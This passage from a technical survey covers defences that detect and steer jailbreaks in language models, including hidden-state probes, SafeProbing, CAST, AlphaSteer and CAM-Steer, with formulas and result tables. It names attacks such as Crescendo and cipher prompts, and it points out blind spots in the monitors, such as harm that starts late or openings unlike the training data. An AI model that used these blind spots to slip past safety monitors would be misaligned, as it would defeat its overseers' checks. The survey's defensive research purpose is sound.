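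Mitra proposes moving the reading to the first response tokens. After the model generates five tokens, the system averages their hidden states at one layer, and a linear probe scores the average. If the score is above 0.5, the system halts generation and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise the answer continues, and a second probe, which read the prompt, still controls steering. The probes are meant to complement each other, with the response probe handling supplied openings and the prompt probe handling requests that are recognisably harmful from the start.

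There is currently no reliable evidence of how well this works. The first version of the study, from June 2026, reported that the two probes together cut harmful responses to prompts with supplied openings from 68% to 8% on Mistral 7B and from 53% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B. In November 2026 Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the study's empirical results unsupported, so neither these figures nor the comparisons with other defences should count as evidence for the method. The notice leaves the theoretical argument in place.

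The design itself has two weaknesses. Harm that begins after the fifth token is outside the probe's window. If the harmful training examples all start with similar phrases, the probe could also miss harmful answers that open differently. A fair test would therefore keep whole styles of opening out of the training data.

### SafeProbing: checking at a fifth of the tokens

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that a jailbroken model sometimes writes something harmful and then adds a disclaimer. Their system, SafeProbing, builds on this by testing how readily the model would add a disclaimer at various points in the answer, without showing the test to the user.

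At each checkpoint, the system takes the answer so far, appends the words "Note that this is", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The measure is the average negative log-probability of the n tokens d₁ to d_n in that continuation:

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is", d₁ … dᵢ₋₁)

A low L means that the disclaimer is a likely continuation of the text so far. SafeProbing halts generation and returns a fixed refusal if L falls below 2.0 at any checkpoint, which happens when the typical probability of each token in the disclaimer is above about 14% (e^−2 ≈ 0.14).

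SafeProbing uses the probabilities at the model's output, so despite its name it has no safety probe in the sense of a classifier on hidden states. The original model writes the answer, and a fine-tuned copy runs the checks. Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples trained the copy to give the disclaimer a high probability after harmful responses and a low one after harmless responses. Because the copy never writes anything, answers that pass the checks are unchanged.

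One worked example in the paper is a long answer about identity theft. The last column below converts L into a typical probability per token.

| Point in the answer | L | e^−L |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 4.37 | 1% |
| Ways of obtaining personal details | 0.16 | 85% |
| Sources of stolen data | 0.07 | 93% |
| Synthetic identities | 0.23 | 79% |
| Closing remarks on prevention | 5.29 | 0.5% |

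A check on the first few tokens or at the end would have passed this answer, because the introduction only states the topic and the closing remarks are about protecting people from fraud. L reflects the most recent text much more than the answer as a whole, so the gate has to detect the harmful passage while the model is writing it, or soon after.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of timing by varying the share of tokens at which the system runs a check. The table averages their results over three of the seven jailbreak methods they used. Defence success is the share of harmful prompts for which Llama Guard 3 classified the final output as safe.

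| Checks | Defence success, Qwen2.5 7B | Defence success, Mistral 7B | Generation time, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6% | 10.5% | 1.00× |
| Only after the full response | 41.1% | 84.5% | Not reported |
| At 5% of tokens | 89.3% | 96.9% | 1.12× |
| At 20% of tokens | 93.2% | 97.8% | 1.48× |

Checking during decoding rather than at the end matters far more for Qwen than for Mistral. For both models, most of the gain comes with the first 5% of tokens. Going from 5% to 20% makes generation about a third slower and adds 4 points for Qwen and 1 for Mistral.

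The extra checks do shorten the time that harmful text goes unnoticed. If each token has an independent one-in-five chance of a check, the first check comes after five harmful tokens on average, and there is about a 1% chance that no check occurs during a 20-token passage. With checks at 5% of tokens, the average rises to 20 tokens and the chance to 36%. Later checks still cover the passage, but the signal may have faded by then, as in the identity-theft example. Faster detection could justify the extra computation for a service that streams its answers, but probably not for one that holds back the complete answer until the checks are over.

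SafeProbing's average defence success across all seven jailbreak methods, with checks at 20% of tokens, was 95.1% on Qwen and 98.2% on Mistral, compared with 31.0% and 12.3% without a defence. Asking the model to assess its own response achieved 80.1% and 93.6%, so SafeProbing's lead over this simpler method is small on Mistral. Results also varied by attack. A separate test on other models used an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. Defence success was 75% on Llama 3.1 8B, 69% on Qwen3 8B and 61% on GLM-4 9B.

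Zhao, Wang and colleagues report that SafeProbing wrongly refused XSTest's harmless questions 18 times with Qwen and 11 times with Mistral. Backtranslation, in which the model guesses the request from its answer, did so 37 and 57 times, though the paper gives these figures only as counts and not as rates. The fine-tuning seems to help mainly by reducing false alarms. Without it, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen increased defence success on the three attacks from 90% to 93%, but also increased wrongful refusals from 23 to 38. The fine-tuned copy reached 93% with 18 wrongful refusals.

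The wording of the disclaimer limits what the system can detect. On harmful answers from Qwen, the average L was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful", so the threshold of 2.0 only works for the first phrase. Advice that is dangerous but legal, such as encouraging extreme dieting, may not make "illegal" a likely next word. The seven jailbreak methods all used requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, so those averages are weak evidence about dangerous but legal advice.

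### SafeSteer (decoding-level): choosing each token by its score

SafeProbing uses repeated checks to decide when to stop, while *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to influence which token comes next. SafeSteer is built for models that accept images as well as text. It is called SafeSteer (decoding-level) here because an earlier, unrelated method has the same name.

At each step, the system takes the model's k most probable next tokens and runs each one through the model to get the hidden state it would produce. A linear probe scores these states, and the system samples the next token according to those scores instead of the model's own probabilities. The text should stay fluent because every candidate is among the model's most probable tokens. The correction happens at every step, before the token is added to the answer, so nothing has to be retracted.

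Zeng and colleagues trained the probe on states from the end of prefill, where a high score means that the request is harmful. When they applied it to generated tokens, refusals scored higher than harmful answers, presumably because the model's state while refusing is typical of harmful requests. The system therefore favours tokens with higher harm scores, which pushes a doubtful answer towards refusal, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

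A second component deals with images. Harmful requests produced states closer to those of harmless requests when they were presented in images than when they were presented in text. When the probe classifies an input as harmful, the system adds a vector at the end of prefill, meant to make image-based attacks look more like text-based ones. The paper's formula subtracts the text average from the image average, which points the vector the opposite way, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

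These are the results without and with the system, in per cent. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench contain image-based attacks, and MM-Vet tests general visual skills.

| Model | ASR on FigStep | ASR on MM-SafetyBench | Refusals of safe requests | Accuracy on MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42.8 → 23.4 | 37.6 → 30.4 | 15.8 → 14.0 | 31.0 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.2 → 1.8 | 15.1 → 1.8 | 21.3 → 15.4 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
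| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12.6 → 0.6 | 2.7 → 0.7 | 22.2 → 11.3 | 46.6 → 56.0 |

The paper's headline improvement of 33.4 points is the FigStep result for Qwen2.5-VL, the largest in the table, although Zeng and colleagues call it an average in one passage. LLaVA, the weakest model, still gave harmful answers to 30% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortlist contains no token that leads towards a refusal, the system can only make the answer less harmful step by step. Accuracy on MM-Vet fell for two models and rose by 9 points for the third. The rise is hard to explain as an effect of a safety filter and suggests that the accuracy figures are noisy.

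On a model with good safety training, combining the probe with the image vector adds little over using either alone. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 15.1% with neither component, 2.5% with only the probe, 2.7% with only the image vector and 1.8% with both. Speed fell by only 5%, from 97.9 to 93.0 tokens per second.

Zeng and colleagues also varied how many decoding steps the probe intervened at, up to 20, and found that more steps made little difference. In their plots, harmful and harmless outputs were clearly separate in the first few steps, but the boundary blurred as the answer went on.

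This seems to contradict SafeProbing, in which checks later in the answer were essential. The results probably differ because the two systems measure different things. The probe in SafeSteer (decoding-level) comes from states at the end of the prompt. In practice it separates refusal from compliance, and which of the two occurs is mostly settled in the first words of the answer. SafeProbing measures whether the latest passage is objectionable, which can change at any point. The attacks also differ, and Zeng and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for harm to appear late. A probe for refusal or compliance is therefore most useful at the start of the answer, while a probe for harmful content has to run throughout.

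### Scoring an unfinished answer

A probe that reads throughout decoding has to score partial answers, but most datasets label only complete ones. The simplest approach is to copy the whole response's label to every token. Then the harmless introduction to the identity-theft answer counts as harmful, and the probe learns to flag introductions. The opposite shortcut is to train only on complete responses, but *From Judgment to Interference* notes that moderators trained this way lose accuracy when they judge incomplete ones. Its monitor learned from labels for both individual tokens and whole responses.

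Labelling tokens by hand is expensive, so ADTGuard estimates where the harm begins from its own earlier scores. In the first round of training, every token in a harmful response has a target of 1. In later rounds, Wei and colleagues look at where the risk score rose during the previous round and give each token the share of the total rise that had happened by then, c. The new target mixes this share with the original label:

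target = β + (1 − β)c

Here β shrinks each round, so the estimate gradually replaces the label. Suppose five tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. After the first token, the score rises by 0.1 at the third token and by 0.5 at the fourth, so c is 0, 0, 0.17, 1 and 1. With β = 0.2, the targets become 0.2, 0.2, 0.33, 1 and 1, so the early tokens now count as mostly harmless.

The method depends on the first round being roughly right. If the monitor gives a high score to an alarming word in the introduction, the next round will place the start of the harm there and reinforce the mistake. Harmless responses limit this problem because their targets are always 0, but only if they contain the same alarming words.

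ADTGuard also keeps a running state from token to token, and its training penalises any fall in the risk score. Its score can therefore still flag an answer after the harmful passage has ended, unlike SafeProbing's L, which returned to a harmless level when the answer turned to prevention. But a false alarm early in a long answer may also persist.

Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes for Anthropic's models with labels only for whole exchanges. They weighted the training loss towards the tokens that matter most for recognising a harmful exchange. A probe is then not penalised heavily for giving a low score to an opening that becomes harmful only in light of what follows.

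### How false alarms add up

False alarms accumulate over repeated checks, as they do with max pooling over a long prompt. A 1,000-token answer with checks at 20% of its tokens has 200 checks. If each one has a 0.1% chance of firing on harmless text, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

A gate that stops at the first alarm would interrupt nearly one in five harmless answers of this length. Reducing that to 1% would require no more than about one false alarm per 20,000 checks (0.005%). Estimating such a low rate takes a very large sample of harmless text.

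Real checks are correlated, like neighbouring tokens in a prompt, because attention carries information from the same earlier words into the hidden states at each one. If a novelist asks for a murder scene, the victim's name may raise the score for several paragraphs. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in a few answers, leaving more answers with none. The chance of a false alarm in an answer would be about 2% if 200 checks amounted to 20 independent ones, and 0.1% if all 200 always agreed. The actual figure depends on the probe and the text, so developers have to count how many complete harmless answers trigger the gate.

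One remedy is to require more than one alarm. With 200 independent checks, the chance of at least two false alarms is 1.7%, and the chance of two in a row is about 0.02%. However, the gate would respond later to real harm because it has to wait for the next check, which comes five tokens later on average at a 20% rate. It could also miss a harmful sentence so short that only one check falls inside it.

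Averaging works in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on the mean score over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

Here z is the probe's weighted sum before the sigmoid, so a value above 0 corresponds to a risk above 50%. Suppose M is 16, harmless tokens score −4, and one stray token scores +6. The average rises to −3.4, and the gate stays closed. If the answer later turns harmful and every token scores +4, the average passes 0 at the ninth harmful token. With a window of 4, it would pass 0 at the third, but two stray tokens at +6 within the same window would trigger a false alarm.

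Both remedies work well against isolated errors but badly against clusters of them. In the murder scene, many neighbouring tokens have high scores, so a second alarm soon follows the first and the average stays high. Only better training examples, with alarming words in harmless answers, can really fix that kind of error.

Acting before the harm appears makes the balance even harder to strike. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads hidden states to predict a harmful continuation before it becomes explicit. Its evaluation on harmful requests allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe examples, which would be far too many for most services if each alarm ended the conversation. The paper also notes that frequent checks slow generation unless each one takes little compute. This favours probes that reuse hidden states over SafeProbing's method, which runs extra tokens through a model at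 every check.

A service can hold back a few tokens so that users don't see harmful text during the delay. In the example with a window of 16, a buffer of nine tokens would be enough. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait an extra 0.18 seconds for the first word, and the text would then arrive at the normal speed.

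## Making the model refuse when the probe fires

When the probe fires, a suppressive system can respond with a refusal vector, a refusal head or a fixed message, in order of increasing force. More forceful responses make refusal more certain but preserve less of the model's own answer.

A refusal vector alters the model's hidden states, but the model still writes the response. Its refusal can name the topic, give a reason or suggest where to find help, but the model may also refuse in the first sentence and then answer anyway. With a refusal head, as in SafeSwitch, the refusal can still refer to the request, though its phrasing will follow the refusals in the head's training data. A fixed message, like the one SafeProbing sends, replaces all of the model's response except any text the user has already received.

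Suppose a gate catches 80% of the harmful requests that a model would have answered. If a vector turns 90% of those into refusals, the system stops 72% of the harmful answers. A fixed message would stop all 80%, because it works every time the gate fires. But a user whose harmless question triggers the gate would then get no answer, whereas a vector of moderate strength will often let a harmless answer through.

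### CAST: one vector for the condition, another for the refusal

Lee and colleagues introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which uses a condition vector c as its probe and a behaviour vector v to induce refusal. They compute a separate pair of vectors for each layer using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most.

For the condition vector, they collected 4,050 harmful prompts, paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt. For the behaviour vector v, they used only harmless instructions. They attached 100 pairs of openings to 100 instructions, with one opening in each pair refusing ("Sorry I can't") and the other complying ("Sure! Let me"), and averaged the hidden states over the opening. Both sides of each pair have the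 same request, so v should capture the difference between refusing and complying. A difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts would also include the difference between the requests.

To test a new prompt, CAST projects its hidden state onto c and measures the cosine similarity between the state and its own projection:

proj_c h = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

h′ = h + αv if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ; otherwise h′ = h

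The formula uses one symbol for the state, but the test reads one layer and the steering acts on others. If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. The state (−3, 4) also gives 0.6, because the projection flips along with the state. The test measures how closely a state lies along the line through c and ignores which way it points. (Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which limits its largest entries and makes this only approximately true.)

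A high similarity therefore doesn't have to mean harm. A grid search tries each candidate layer, mostly in the first half of the network, with each threshold, counting prompts as harmful either above or below it. It classifies all the training prompts under each combination and keeps the one with the highest F1. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the search chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048, which corresponds to an angle of more than 87 degrees. For Zephyr 7B it chose layer 2 and a similarity above 0.558, so the setting for one model wouldn't work on the other.

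CAST runs the test once, during prefill. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds v at the chosen layers in every later forward pass, so the vector affects each token of the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. These are the shares of prompts that five of the models refused, in per cent:

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: v always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: original | Harmless: v always on | Harmless: CAST |
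|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's safety training and no steering, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought back most of NeuralDaredevil's refusals, even though the model's makers had removed its refusal direction.

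The table can also be used to estimate how often the gate fired. If whether the gate fires on a prompt is independent of how the model would have responded, the gate's recall on Hermes is (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3) = 81%, and its false-alarm rate is (2.4 − 1.0) / (91.8 − 1.0) = 1.5%. The same calculation gives a recall of 76 to 83% on the other models in the table. Most of the failures on Hermes therefore occurred because the gate didn't fire. Replacing the vector with a fixed message would have raised the refusal rate only from 83% to about 85%.

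These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Lee and colleagues had a language model write the harmful training prompts as variations on SORRY-Bench's own, so many test prompts probably closely resemble training prompts. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, so the false-alarm rate on other kinds of text is unknown. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained any word or phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "harmful", "violence" and "consequences". A response that explained how to commit a crime and mentioned that it was illegal would have counted as a refusal.

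CAST can also enforce rules about topics. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice, and joined them with "or" to make a model refuse several topics at once. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything *except* one topic, which could suit a health assistant. This worked better when the permitted topic was very different in meaning from the others. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others tended to interfere.

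### What refusal steering costs when it is always on

The gate in CAST limits how often the vector acts, but when the gate fires by mistake, the vector still alters the response. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the damage from a different kind of steering vector in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training.

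A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, has an activation that gives its share in the sum. The autoencoder here had 24,576 features, of which 32 were active for any one token. To steer, O'Brien and colleagues fixed one feature's activation at a constant C and left the others as they were, along with whatever part of the state the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. If the feature has direction f and natural activation a, the result is:

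h′ = h + (C − a)f

This is ordinary vector addition, with a larger push when the feature is less active already.

O'Brien and colleagues found candidates for the feature with a single prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then fixed the activations of candidate features at 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that includes jailbreak attempts. The table shows the effect, in per cent, of the feature that raised refusals most consistently, at two strengths, alongside the effect of a system prompt that asked the model to consider safety. Crescendo is an attack that escalates over several turns, MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school arithmetic.

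| Measure | No steering | C = 10 | C = 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful prompts (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Attack success (Crescendo) | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| Refuses harmless prompts (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Refuses harmless prompts (XSTest) | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

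The loss of accuracy is more surprising than the over-refusal, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the knowledge and arithmetic tests. The model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, some scores fell even further. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the damage seems to come from holding any feature at an unnaturally high value, whether or not it relates to safety. A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

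The work dates from 2024 and covers one small autoencoder per model, so a larger one might contain a cleaner refusal feature. O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when a classifier flagged the prompt, and tried a first version of this. Later methods, AlphaSteer in 2025 and CAM-Steer in 2026, adjust the steering strength based on the prompt.

### AlphaSteer: near-zero steering on benign prompts

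A vector that shrinks to almost nothing on harmless prompts needs no separate gate. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, obtain one by multiplying the hidden state by a learned matrix Δ, where λ sets the overall strength:

h′ = h + λΔh

Δh should be close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. Δ meets the first requirement if it responds only to the part of a state that lies in the null space of the benign states, meaning the set of directions at right angles to all of them. Benign states have no such part, so Δh is zero for them.

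Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let the benign states be (2, 1) and (4, 2), which lie on one line through the origin. The null space is the line at right angles to it, through (−1, 2). Let one harmful state be (1, 3), and let r = (3, 1). The number

g = −0.2h₁ + 0.4h₂

is zero everywhere on the benign line and 1 at the harmful state, so adding g × r does what is wanted. As a matrix, Δ has the rows (−0.6, 1.2) and (−0.2, 0.4).

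| State | g | Steering added (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Benign (4, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Harmful (1, 3) | 1 | (3, 1) |
| New request (2, 2) | 0.4 | (1.2, 0.4) |
| New request (3, 0) | −0.6 | (−1.8, −0.6) |

The request at (2, 2) gets a mild push towards refusal. The request at (3, 0) lies on the other side of the benign line, and AlphaSteer pushes it away from refusal. AlphaSteer would therefore help an attack that reached such a state.

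In a real model, Sheng and colleagues record the last-token states of many benign prompts and compute the directions in which those states have the least weight. With enough prompts, every direction has some weight, so they treat the smallest few per cent of the weights as zero. They then fit Δ by least squares, with a penalty on large values, to map the harmful training states to r. Treating more weights as zero gives the fit more directions for detecting harm, but it also lets more steering reach benign prompts.

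AlphaSteer is in effect a linear probe whose score sets the strength of an ordinary refusal vector. The fit has the same target r for every harmful prompt, so the solution always has the form Δh = (w · h)r for some list of weights w, just as in the example. This makes the method more like conditional steering than it first appears, though Sheng and colleagues present the learned matrix as an alternative. AlphaSteer doesn't need the hand-set thresholds of conditional steering, but an operator still has to choose λ and the share of directions to treat as empty. The null-space guarantee covers only prompts whose states resemble the benign sample.

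The tests used seven jailbreak methods on 100 harmful questions from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Utility is the average of four scores: one for answering XSTest's harmless questions, one for following general instructions, and one for each of two sets of mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Defence: none | Defence: r always on | Defence: AlphaSteer | Utility: none | Utility: r always on | Utility: AlphaSteer |
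|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer protects nearly as well as a permanent refusal vector, with almost no loss of utility, while CAST solved none of the mathematics problems in the same tests. AlphaSteer's weakest result was 63% on Llama against an attack that writes requests in cipher. Sheng and colleagues did not test large reasoning models.

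### CAM-Steer: a separate risk for each kind of harm

A request to use someone's personal details to steal money involves both privacy and fraud, and a steering vector built for one may not affect the other. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes CAM-Steer, which estimates the risk in each of seven categories and combines the matching directions.

For each category k, the system stores the average hidden state of unsafe prompts, u_k, and of safe ones, s_k, both scaled to length 1. It scales the new state to length 1 as well, giving z, and computes a margin:

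m_k = z · u_k − z · s_k

The risk w_k is 0 if the margin is below the level that 95% of safe prompts stay under, and 1 if it is above the median for unsafe prompts. It rises in a straight line between the two. Each category also has a direction, from the unsafe average to the safe one, and a maximum angle φ_k. The system removes the part of each direction that runs parallel to z, adds up what remains with the risks as weights, and scales the sum to length 1 to get d. Then it rotates the state towards d:

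θ = (largest w_k) × (average of φ_k, weighted by w_k)

h′ = ‖h‖ (z cos θ + d sin θ)

On Llama 3.1 8B, the maximum angles are 22.5° for privacy and 37.5° for financial crime. If a prompt has a risk of 0.8 for privacy, 0.4 for financial crime and zero elsewhere, the weighted average is 27.5° and the state turns by 0.8 × 27.5° = 22°. The rotation keeps the state's length. For example, turning (3, 4) by 30° towards (0.8, −0.6) gives about (4.60, 1.96), which still has length 5. Adding the same sideways step to (3, 4) instead gives (5, 2.5), which has length 5.59.

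It isn't obvious why this should produce refusals. In the two-dimensional example at the start, moving a state from the harmful average towards the harmless one made the model more likely to answer. The prompts may partly explain the difference. They came from BeaverTails, whose labels depend on the answers, so prompts labelled "safe" can include alarming questions that got a careful reply.

The share of harmful prompts that each system blocked, in per cent, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

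| Test | No steering | CAST | AlphaSteer | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, Qwen3 8B | 86.4 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| Seven categories, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 69.1 | 77.1 | 92.7 |
| Seven categories, Gemma 2 9B | 94.4 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 97.5 |
| Two to five categories at once, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 58.9 | 72.9 | 87.7 |
| Seven jailbreak methods, Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | 67.9 | 62.1 | 82.0 |

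CAST and AlphaSteer do worse than no steering in several of these tests, and AlphaSteer's 62% on jailbreaks is far below the 97% its developers reported on an earlier Qwen model. The two tests used different models, prompts and judges, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Even so, a drop that large is a reason to distrust any figure that only a method's developers have measured. CAM-Steer's 82% comes from directions built for the same seven jailbreak families used in the test, so it is little evidence of how the method handles new attacks. On seven harm categories without directions of their own, CAM-Steer improved Qwen3's defence only from 94.1% to 95.6%.

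The separate categories seem to help. With a single detector and a single direction, the success rate fell by 5.8 points on Qwen3, 4.8 on Llama and 1.3 on Gemma. The case for rotation is weaker. Replacing it with plain addition lowered the success rate on Llama by 9.2 points, but by only 2.4 when Wang and colleagues made the added step move the state exactly as far as the rotation did. With angles of at most 45°, the distances moved by the two additive versions differ by 8% or less, and it is hard to see why that would change the success rate by nearly 7 points.

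Steering activated on none of Qwen3's ordinary test questions, 3.8% of Llama's and 16.2% of Gemma's. Scores on the six utility benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. Gemma's false alarms mostly had low risk scores, so the rotations were small, which is the main advantage of a graded response.

### Choosing strength, layer and duration

A steering strength published for one model may not work for another. Lee and colleagues used α = 1.1 on Zephyr and 26 on Danube, because the hidden states differ in scale and the vectors act on different numbers of layers. An operator has to raise the strength gradually from zero, recording both refusals of harmful prompts and performance on harmless ones. The best setting is usually the lowest one at which refusals level off. On Phi-3 Mini, raising C from 10 to 12 increased refusals on WildGuard by 5 points but reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 34 points.

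The harmless half of the sweep should run with the gate forced open. Otherwise the operator never learns how steering affects harmless questions that trigger a false alarm. CAM-Steer's results for Qwen3 illustrate the problem. Wang and colleagues chose the angles by defence success, preferring a smaller intervention only to break ties, and six of the seven categories ended up at 150°, the largest angle they allowed. A full rotation of 150° moves a state by 1.93 times its own length, almost as far as reversing it. Steering never came on during the utility tests, so the perfect utility scores don't show how such a rotation would affect a harmless question.

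It helps if the probe reads an earlier layer than the ones being steered, because its result can then determine whether to steer the later layers in the same pass. CAST's settings allow this on every model, with harmfulness tests at layers 2 to 15 and steering that begins at layer 10 or later. Refusal steering tends to work over a range of middle and late layers, and in a sweep on Qwen3, CAM-Steer beat the unsteered model at every layer that Wang and colleagues tried. O'Brien and colleagues picked layer 6 because the autoencoder trained best there, but that doesn't guarantee that steering works well at that layer.

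CAST adds its vector at every token of the answer, while CAM-Steer changes only one hidden state, at the last token of the prompt. The model then generates normally, though later tokens can still draw on the altered state through attention. A model mostly settles whether to refuse in its first few words, so a short intervention may be enough when the gate reads the prompt, and it limits the harm of a false alarm. It is less suited to a gate that fires in the middle of an answer, because the vector has to work against all the compliant text already written. A fixed message is probably safer in that case.

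Steering that is too weak typically produces a half-refusal. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a rival method made Llama first say it couldn't help with illegal activities and then describe how identity theft works.

Excessive steering is easier to miss, because no single benchmark reliably reveals it. With AlphaSteer's refusal vector permanently on, Llama answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless questions but still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems, while Qwen2.5 answered 72% of the XSTest questions but solved only 1% of the problems. An operator who ran only one of the two tests could have approved a badly damaged model. The problem is often visible earlier in the output text. With CAST's vector applied without its gate, the small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro, on the grounds that the request related to its capabilities. CAM-Steer's refusal in the identity-theft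 example began with a stray full stop, and the raw output contained extra speaker labels.

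## Steering towards a safe answer other than refusal

When a gate fires, a system can steer the model towards a safe answer that is still somewhat useful, instead of a refusal. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may want to clean a bathroom safely or to hurt somebody, and the prompt often doesn't show which. A bare refusal doesn't tell someone who only wants to clean safely what was wrong with the question or where else to look.

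Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people on answers to ambiguous requests in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Each participant read an innocent or a malicious reason for making the request, then saw an answer that GPT-4o had written in one of five styles, from a one-line refusal to full compliance. General information without actionable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and the reason for asking made almost no difference. But participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned reason was malicious, so these ratings measure satisfaction and can't show whether an answer is safe. The answers with general information were also deliberately vague, with no notice that anything had been left out, which could mislead someone who took them as complete.

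Tone matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 3,200 responses from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Most models gave ethical reasons for refusing, and they softened their refusals mainly by offering safer alternatives, seldom by addressing the user's feelings. Li and colleagues argue that a judgemental refusal on a sensitive subject can shame or provoke people, but they did not measure how anyone reacted.

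A refusal, however, is short and predictable, and leaves little room for harmful detail. A useful alternative has to stay close to the forbidden topic, so each extra sentence could reveal something harmful. Alternatives are also harder to check. In *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), three people and GPT-4o labeled 300 responses to harmful prompts. GPT-4o's labels matched the human majority 99% of the time on whether a response refused, but 91% of the time on whether it offered a constructive alternative.

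### Safe-completion training

OpenAI trains redirection into a model's weights, a method it calls safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with refusal training through two equally dangerous requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the first in full because it sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which sounded a little more suspicious.

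Safe-completion training first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a relevant alternative. The scores below are invented.

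| Response to a request for dangerous detail | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score gives a clearly unsafe answer zero, however helpful it is. But a borderline answer can still score higher than a bare refusal, so the method depends on how much borderline detail lowers the safety score.

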